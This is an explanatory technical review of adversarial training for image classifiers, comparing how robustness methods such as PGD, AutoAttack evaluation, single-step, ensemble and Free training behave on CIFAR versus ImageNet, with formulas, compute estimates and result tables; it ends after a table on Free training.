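# Do robustness gains on CIFAR carry over to adversarial training on ImageNet?

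## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the image. Researchers develop and compare most versions of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, because training on ImageNet, the standard collection of larger ones, takes far more computation. Anyone who wants a robust classifier for realistic images therefore assumes that what helped on CIFAR will also help on ImageNet. Testing this assumption requires measurable definitions of "robust" and "carry over".

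### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes a classifier get it wrong. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.01 raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Every change then raises the total, which increases by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 and may well change sign. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

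Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With each pixel free to move by 0.25, the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the weights with the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image:

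$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. The attack requires one gradient computation.

### Threat models and the radius

"Small" needs a definition too. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, usually all those whose length under some norm stays within a radius $\varepsilon$. Two norms dominate the literature. For a perturbation $\delta$ with one entry per colour value,

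$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ radius limits the largest change to any single colour value and lets the attacker change all of them at once. Researchers write it in steps of 1/255 because 8-bit colour runs from 0 to 255, and the usual choices are 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of the changes across all values. In an image with 10,000 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 permits a change of half the full range to one value, or a change of 0.005 to every value, which is little more than one colour step. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on the same image permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of about 3.1, so a robustness score means very little without its norm and radius.

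The standard setting is also white-box: the attacker knows the network and all its weights.

### The training objective, and one step of it

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss the attacker can cause there:

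$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the threat model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the minimization outside them. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation would fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

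Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM-like steps and returns to the allowed set after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects back into the set. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, both on the 0–255 colour scale.

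A colour value of 100 in a training image may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value in the image. If the gradient for this value is positive, the value goes up to 105. Two more such steps would bring it to 109, so the projection puts it back at 108. The attack changes every other colour value by the same rule at the same time. The weights stay fixed throughout the seven steps. The trainer then feeds the attacked image to the network with its correct label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes one ordinary optimisation step. For the next batch, the attack starts again against the new weights. Each update therefore needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

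Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at the attacked image, even though the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, guarantees that this gradient can be used to lower the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximiser. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient attacks rarely miss a much worse perturbation nearby. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and none came from ImageNet.

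Robustness reduces clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared public robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found a mean loss of 7.9 percentage points for 41 CIFAR-10 models and 8.5 for 30 ImageNet models, each at the dataset's usual ℓ∞ radius.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. An attack can only show that an image fails. If it finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the attack may have been too weak to find one, and the image is counted as robust either way. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a measured robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under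 seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

The gap can exceed ten points when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Using adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training was among the defences that held up. They also listed warning signs, such as one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones and attacks that still fail on some images when the radius has no limit.

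This problem can arise even without a deliberate trick in the design. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under a strong cross-entropy attack. An attack using a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

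### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point found.
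- APGD-DLR uses the same search with the "difference of logits ratio" loss. This divides the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score by another gap between scores, so that any rescaling cancels. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again for nine target classes, where the APGD attacks look for any adversarial example within the radius.
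- Square Attack never touches the gradient. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in the ensemble. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models that had no random components, and for all but one they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

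AutoAttack is commonly used to measure robustness on both datasets, but it may not test them equally thoroughly. Its targeted attacks try nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only the likeliest ones on ImageNet. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites a criticism by Lorenz and colleagues that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution. Neither point undermines comparisons between two models on the same dataset, which matter most here.

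### RobustBench's two scores

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard and model collection around AutoAttack. They exclude classifiers that could withstand the standard test without being robust. An eligible classifier must have gradients that are not generally zero, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

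AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Usually the two almost agree. One early exception was a CIFAR-10 defence for which Xiao and colleagues claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack thirty times. They suspected an overestimate because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had succeeded on many images where the gradient attacks had failed. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

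Small changes to the protocol also affect scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports scores about 0.5% above RobustBench's from tests that omitted FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. A gap of that size between two papers may come entirely from differences in testing.

### Sign, rank and size

A claim that a method "carries over" from CIFAR to ImageNet can mean three things, and a method may satisfy one without the others.

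A robustness gain carries over in sign if the method also raises robust accuracy on ImageNet. Rank carries over if methods keep their order, so that the best choice on CIFAR is also the best on ImageNet. Size carries over if the gain is about as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR. Rank matters most when choosing between methods, and size matters when deciding whether a method is worth its extra training time.

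Size has two reasonable measures. The plain one is the gain $g$ in percentage points. The other is the share of the remaining robust error that the method removes. For a baseline robust accuracy of $r$ per cent, this is

$$\frac{g}{100 - r}.$$

They can disagree, as these invented numbers show:

| | Baseline | With the method | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | 50% | 55% | 5 | 5/50 = 10% |
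| Large dataset | 30% | 36% | 6 | 6/70 ≈ 8.6% |

The gain was larger on the large dataset when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as the share of error removed. The share accounts for the different room for improvement, but it is also flawed because the remaining error includes images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. A method that only improves resistance to perturbations cannot correct those mistakes.

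For rank, the usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ methods on each dataset, let $d_i$ be the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

$\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two neighbours swap places among five methods, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho$ = 0.9. If the best and worst swap instead, the sum is 32 and $\rho$ = −0.6. A high value is weak evidence when there are few methods. For example, three methods fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

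### Why controlled comparisons count for more

A model's leaderboard score depends on its training method, but also on the network, the training images, the length of training and the amount of tuning. In the model list that accompanies the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 entries from one 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. Both use the same architecture, but the version trained with extra images scores 65.87% and the version without them 57.14%. A reader who compared the higher score with a rival method's entry, without noticing the extra data, could credit the method with nearly nine points that came from the images.

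A controlled comparison removes this ambiguity. The same team trains two models that differ only in the method under test and attacks both in the same way, so any difference in score comes from the method or from chance. Chance is not negligible. The example command for ImageNet in the RobustBench software tests 5,000 images, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two models tested on the same images share some of that error, but training adds more variation, because a run from a different random start produces a somewhat different model.

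Properly testing whether a gain carries over from CIFAR to ImageNet requires four training runs, one with the method and one without it on each dataset. Even then, the two pairs usually differ in more than their images, because the customary perturbation radius is different and the network often is too.

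## Why defences are developed on CIFAR and what changes on ImageNet

In 2021, RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboards listed 63 models for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 6 for ImageNet, according to Croce and colleagues. Most of this imbalance comes from the amount of computation ImageNet requires. A researcher with one graphics processor (GPU) can train a robust CIFAR classifier in a few days, while early ImageNet runs used dozens of GPUs at once. Moving to ImageNet also changes the number of images, the number of classes, the image size and the perturbation radius, and any of these may explain why a method behaves differently there.

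### The datasets side by side

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and software usually resizes each one and crops it to 224×224 pixels before classification.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
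| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 |
| Usual input size | 32×32 | 32×32 | 224×224 |
| Colour values per input | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual ℓ∞ radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

ImageNet has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10 but more than CIFAR-100. This matters because robust training needs more data than ordinary training. A method that helps on both CIFAR sets has therefore worked with both more and fewer images per class than ImageNet has. The two sets don't test whether a method works across image sizes or radii, because both use the same image size and radius.

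Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier literature, on the principle that a permitted perturbation should never change an image's true label. ImageNet's leaderboard scores would be far lower at CIFAR's radius of 8/255 than at its own 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists results at both radii for several networks, each trained for the radius at which it was tested. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has a robust accuracy of 33.2% at 4/255 and 19.7% at 8/255. For XCiT-L, a large transformer, the figures are 47.6% and 28.7%.

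### What a training run costs

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for ordinary training by about the same factor on every dataset. With $K$ attack steps, each batch takes $K+1$ gradient computations instead of one (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Each gradient computation consists of a forward pass, which produces the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which produces the gradient.

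This rule slightly overestimates the compute needed, because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measures compute in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A ten-step update with TRADES, a popular loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image, takes 27 units: 20 for the attack steps, 1 for the clean outputs that the attack uses, and 6 for the weight update. That is 9 times the compute of an ordinary update, rather than the 11 times given by the simple rule.

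In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), one-step adversarial training on two GPUs took about twice as long as ordinary training and about a third as long as seven-step adversarial training. The speedup was similar on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

The difference in training compute between CIFAR and ImageNet must then come from the number of images and the compute needed to process each one. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images, and each has 49 times as many colour values. The actual difference is far smaller than the product of these ratios, about 1,250, because researchers use different networks on the two datasets.

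On CIFAR, a common choice is WRN-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels, the separate features that it computes at each position. In its first stage it keeps 160 channels at all 32×32 = 1,024 positions. A layer of 3×3 filters there needs

$$9 \times 160 \times 160 \times 1{,}024 \approx 236 \text{ million}$$

multiply-add operations. Later stages halve the width and height of the grid and double the channels, which leaves the cost per layer unchanged. The network has 21 such layers, which together need about 5.0 billion operations, and the remaining layers bring the total to about 5.2 billion. ResNet-50 shrinks its 224×224 input to a 56×56 grid before most of its layers, and it uses fewer channels for much of the work. Singh and colleagues list it at 4.1 billion operations per image.

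Processing a full-size ImageNet image in ResNet-50 takes slightly less computation than processing a CIFAR image in WRN-28-10. But with these networks, one pass over the ImageNet training set takes about 20 times as much computation as one pass over CIFAR's. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-B, a newer and larger convolutional network that needs 15.4 billion operations per image, raises the factor to about 75.

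Early estimates were much more discouraging. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) calculated that PGD training on ImageNet would take over 1,500 days on one Titan GPU. A CIFAR-10 model had needed about 9 million attacked images, and the paper assumed that ImageNet would need at least 100 times more, or about 900 million images. That is 700 passes over the training set, while the ImageNet models that Singh and colleagues compare needed only 50 to 300. At the attack speed measured in 2018, even 100 passes would have taken about 210 days, which is still far too long for one GPU.

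Researchers who did train on ImageNet therefore spread the work over many machines. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first successful scaling of PGD training to ImageNet, which used 53 parallel workers. Published training times, taken from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) for CIFAR and *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) for ImageNet, give an idea of the gap. GPU hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

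| Network and dataset | Attack steps | Hardware and time | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1 Titan X, about 4 days | about 96 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30 | 64 V100s, 92 hours | 5,888 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 30 | 128 GPUs, 78 hours | 9,984 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 30 | 128 GPUs, 94 hours | 12,032 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a V100 is much faster than a Titan X, 30 attack steps need almost four times as many passes as seven, and part of the ImageNet time went to choosing a separate radius for each training image. But they show why people work on CIFAR. Comparing ten variants of a method, with three runs of each, would take about 2,900 GPU hours at the CIFAR rate, half of what the single ResNet-50 run took.

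### Compromises on ImageNet

The easiest way to reduce computation is to use a weaker attack during training. By the $K+1$ rule, going from 30 steps to two would cut the ResNet-50 run from 5,888 GPU hours to about 570. Researchers are interested in single-step methods for the same reason, since these need even less computation. All the ImageNet models in Singh and colleagues' main comparison were trained with one to three attack steps, whereas CIFAR training typically uses seven to ten. They used ten steps when they fine-tuned their ImageNet models on CIFAR.

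Training with the weaker attack seems to reduce robustness only slightly. Singh and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt to 46.4% robust accuracy with one attack step and 47.5% with two. In a longer run, a third step raised the score from 49.5% to 50.2%, and on a much larger ConvNeXt it added only 0.1 points. They did not go beyond three steps, and they started from networks that already classified clean images well, so the result may not hold for other training recipes. Using fewer steps also makes carry-over harder to test, because if a CIFAR method depends on a ten-step attack, an ImageNet experiment with two steps tests a different version of it.

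The compute needed on ImageNet also limits repeated runs and tuning. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU hours on A100s, which are faster than V100s, for their paper. Even then, they left out two families of architecture, did not repeat a detailed design study on their larger network, and trained their medium-sized models for only 50 passes over the data. Their main comparison gives one score per model, with no measure of variation between runs.

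Too little tuning can make a good method look bad. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Making it ten times stronger reduced a small ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5%, while making it ten times weaker changed the score by only 0.3 points. Someone who tried a new CIFAR method only once on ImageNet, with a badly chosen setting, could easily conclude that the method does not carry over.

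Testing also takes a lot of compute. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on a V100 for a robust WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet took 1.6 hours, but it is a small network with only 25% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network. Croce and colleagues judged it infeasible to test every model on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so they used a fixed random sample of 5,000. Near 50% accuracy, this sample gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR's 10,000 test images. Different versions of the same image-processing libraries also changed a model's clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points. Croce and colleagues suspected small differences in how the libraries resize images, and they noticed no such problem on CIFAR.

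### Image size and radius

A radius of 4/255 looks like half the attack that 8/255 permits, but an ImageNet attacker can change 49 times as many values. The longest ℓ2 perturbation inside an ℓ∞ ball changes every one of the $d$ values by $\varepsilon$, so its length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$:

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7 \quad\text{(CIFAR)}, \qquad \tfrac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1 \quad\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

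By this measure, the largest perturbation allowed on ImageNet is about 3.5 times as large as on CIFAR. But if the image's values have the same typical size, its own ℓ2 length grows by a factor of seven, so the largest perturbation is half as large relative to the image as on CIFAR. We therefore can't tell which attack is stronger from any single number.

Suppose someone enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block, so that only the image size changes. An attacker can enlarge any perturbation of the small image in the same way without exceeding the ℓ∞ radius, and can also try patterns that vary within the blocks, so a fixed ℓ∞ radius gives the attacker at least as many options on the larger image. A fixed ℓ2 radius has the opposite effect, because the attacker must spread the same total change over more values. The usual CIFAR ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows an average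 change of 2.3 colour steps per value, while the ℓ2 radius of 2 that Singh and colleagues use on ImageNet allows only 1.3.

Larger images also help the classifier, since they preserve more detail. To find out which effect wins, Singh and colleagues took eight networks trained at 224×224 pixels and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384, without retraining. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, every network did best at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points. They then tested their large ConvNeXt-B at other radii:

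| Test setting | 192 px | 224 px | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, increasing the resolution from 224 to 288 pixels raises robust accuracy by 1.1 points, but at 8/255 it lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points. The 0.6-point drop is only 30 of the 5,000 test images and could be noise, but the 2.5-point drop at 320 pixels is less likely to be. Singh and colleagues attribute the drops to the larger radius, which they say strengthens the attack at high resolution by more than the gain in clean accuracy can offset.

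Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, saw a similar reversal. They rescaled small greyscale images of digits and clothing, trained networks on each size, and used image compression as the defence. Networks trained on larger images tended to be more robust at small radii, but at 16/255 those trained on the smallest images often did much better. Without the defence, networks trained on the smallest images were the most robust in almost every test. They did not use adversarial training, so this is only indirect support.

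Image size complicates comparisons between ImageNet scores, but rarely between CIFAR scores, because CIFAR models normally take images at their original size. Croce and colleagues allow ImageNet models to use any input resolution, treating it as a design choice like the architecture, and apply the same 4/255 perturbation limit to all of them. They acknowledge that the resulting attacks are "not fully comparable". Testing ConvNeXt-B at 256 pixels raised its score by 1.2 points without any change to training. A one-point gain on ImageNet is therefore little evidence for a new training method if the method also uses larger images.

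### Does low resolution make CIFAR a poor guide?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, claim that results on low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10 "do not generalize well to higher resolution images". Their experiments test whether a detector can identify an attack, so they don't show whether robustness gains from training methods carry over.

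They trained WRN-28-10 networks in the ordinary way, without adversarial training, and attacked them. They then built a simple detector. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and passes the strengths of these patterns to a standard classifier that decides whether the image has been attacked. An attack succeeds only if it fools the network and also gets past the detector. Besides AutoAttack, they tried DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which look for the smallest perturbation that works. For ImageNet they used shrunken copies of the same images. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded, for a detector that sees only the image:

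| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 px | ImageNet, 32 px | ImageNet, 64 px | ImageNet, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 14.9% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% | 41.3% |

On ImageNet, AutoAttack at 8/255 becomes easier to detect as the images grow, and because the images are otherwise the same, resolution is the likely cause. But the detector was already perfect on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result alone would have predicted the result at 128 pixels almost exactly. At ImageNet's usual radius of 4/255, the detector misses far more attacks. At 1/255, AutoAttack is about as hard to detect as DeepFool, and it still fools nearly all of these undefended ImageNet networks. The size of the perturbation therefore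 explains much of why AutoAttack is easy to detect, but not all of it. On 128-pixel images, a detector that also used the network's internal activations missed only 6.7% of AutoAttack's images at 1/255, compared with 46.7% of DeepFool's.

A bigger problem with applying the claim to adversarial training is that Lorenz and colleagues never compared two training methods on either dataset, and none of their networks were trained to resist attacks. Their attackers also didn't try to evade the detector. Many defences have failed against adaptive attacks, so their detection rate is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it. The paper gives a reason to doubt that AutoAttack resembles a realistic attack, but no evidence about whether gains in robust accuracy carry over from CIFAR to ImageNet.

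### Datasets between CIFAR and ImageNet

Researchers who lack the compute to train on ImageNet often add an experiment on a smaller version of it. Each version is closer to ImageNet than CIFAR is in some ways but not in others.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images per class | Usual input size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 64×64 |
| Imagenette | about 9,500 | 10 | about 950 | up to 224×224 |
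| ImageNet-100 | about 128,000 | 100 | about 1,280 | 224×224 |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 32×32 or 64×64 |

Tiny ImageNet is the closest to CIFAR. It has as many images per class as CIFAR-100 but twice as many classes, and its images are twice as wide and twice as high. Papers commonly keep CIFAR's radius of 8/255 for it. A gain on Tiny ImageNet shows that a method still works after a modest change of dataset, but leaves most of the change from CIFAR to ImageNet untested.

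ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet containing 100 of its classes. It matches ImageNet in image size and images per class, so the main difference is that it has fewer classes and therefore fewer images in total. With the same network, one pass over ImageNet-100 takes a tenth of the compute of a pass over ImageNet. Different papers choose different sets of 100 classes, so their scores are hard to compare.

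Downsampled ImageNet keeps all of ImageNet's images and classes but shrinks the pictures, so it is the best tool for isolating the effect of resolution. If a CIFAR method also worked on 32×32 ImageNet but failed on the full-size version at the same radius, the likely cause would be the larger images or the different network they require. With WRN-28-10, however, this experiment takes more compute than training ResNet-50 on the full-size images, because WRN-28-10 needs 5.2 billion operations for each 32×32 image. At 64×64 it needs four times as many. Downsampling saves compute only if the network is smaller too.

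Imagenette takes the least compute of the four and is the riskiest to rely on. It has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. Its images can be as large as ImageNet's, but it has only a fifth as many training images as CIFAR-10, which makes it even less like ImageNet in the amount of data. Singh and colleagues found that some conclusions from an earlier study of vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette did not hold on ImageNet.

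## Single-step adversarial training

The fastest way to train a robust classifier is to attack each batch with one FGSM step instead of seven or more PGD steps. Each update with FGSM takes two gradient computations, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. One step is enough if the loss is close to linear within the allowed radius, because the gradient is then nearly the same throughout and FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation. If the loss is curved, a single step can land far from that perturbation.

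On CIFAR-10, single-step adversarial training gives about five points less robust accuracy than multi-step training, and a badly chosen step size can destroy all robustness within a few epochs. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation radius is smaller, this gap seems to be smaller and the collapse less of a risk.

### The first attempt on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial examples, weighted 0.3 times as heavily as the clean images. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it doesn't need the correct label. They drew a new radius of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at one fixed radius had become robust only at that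 radius.

The table shows the network's accuracy at a radius of 4/255. Both multi-step attacks take five steps of one colour value each.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| Five steps towards the least likely class | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Five FGSM steps | 28.1% | 25.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as it was on clean images, but it did about as badly against an attack with five smaller steps as a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and his co-authors also tried training on multi-step attacks, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. PGD training later worked on ImageNet with ordinary ResNets.

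They found a second problem when they trained and tested with plain FGSM. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, so the attack made images easier to classify. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and adds a simple, predictable pattern to the image, so a network can learn to recognize the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the label and with multi-step attacks, whose patterns are harder to predict.

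Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier MNIST network, they found that it leaked only 79 labels out of 10,000. Adversarial training had raised clean accuracy in earlier work, but on ImageNet it lowered it by a little under one point. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training limits overfitting, which helps when labelled images are scarce but not on ImageNet, where even the training error is high.

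### Ensemble adversarial training

Why did a network that resisted one large step fail against five small ones? Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that single-step training only minimizes the loss at the point FGSM finds. Training can achieve that by making the network robust, but it can also curve the loss around each image until the gradient is a poor guide to the worst perturbation:

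$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Kurakin and colleagues' network. In an ordinary Inception v3, a single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but in the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained version's gradients were larger on average, but following them did little to raise the loss. At a radius of 16/256, the single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%. Using half the radius for a random step and the other half for a gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps produced 58.3%, so near the original image a random first step worked better than a gradient step.

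To remedy this, they took some of the training perturbations from other networks that were already trained and had fixed weights. The network in training can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradients. The perturbations are still useful because adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. For Inception-ResNet v2, a larger network, this reduced the worst error rate from 34.5% to 27.0% under attacks transferred from unseen networks. The error rate on clean images was 20.2%.

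That is a real gain against an attacker who can't see the weights. In the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, the model placed first among 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy subset of ImageNet. After Tramèr and colleagues released the model, most entries in the final round built on it.

The gain did not hold against stronger attacks. When attackers had access to the weights, multi-step attacks and the random-start attack produced error rates similar to those of Kurakin and colleagues' network. The competition's overall winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. *Adversarial Training for Free!* also cites later work by Uesato and colleagues, who reduced the accuracy of defences published by members of the first- and second-placed teams to below 1% at a radius of only 2/255. Ensemble training is not a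 solution by the white-box standard used for robust accuracy today.

### Reusing the gradient

*Adversarial Training for Free!* saves computation in a different way, by computing the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass, whereas PGD training uses separate passes. Backpropagation already works backwards through the network's layers to compute the weight gradient, and continuing to the image takes little extra work. Free training then updates the weights and moves the perturbation by the full radius, clipping it to the allowed range.

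Each image gets only one attack step per pass, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$. The final perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next. With $m = 8$, eight passes provide eight attack steps and eight weight updates, whereas seven-step PGD uses eight passes for one weight update.

On CIFAR-10, Free training took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training, while seven-step PGD training took 5,418. The table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, with a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet.

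| Dataset | Free, m = 4 | Free, m = 8 | Two-step PGD | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.4% | 46.2% | – | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.2% | 25.6% | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet | 31.8% | – | 36.3% | – |

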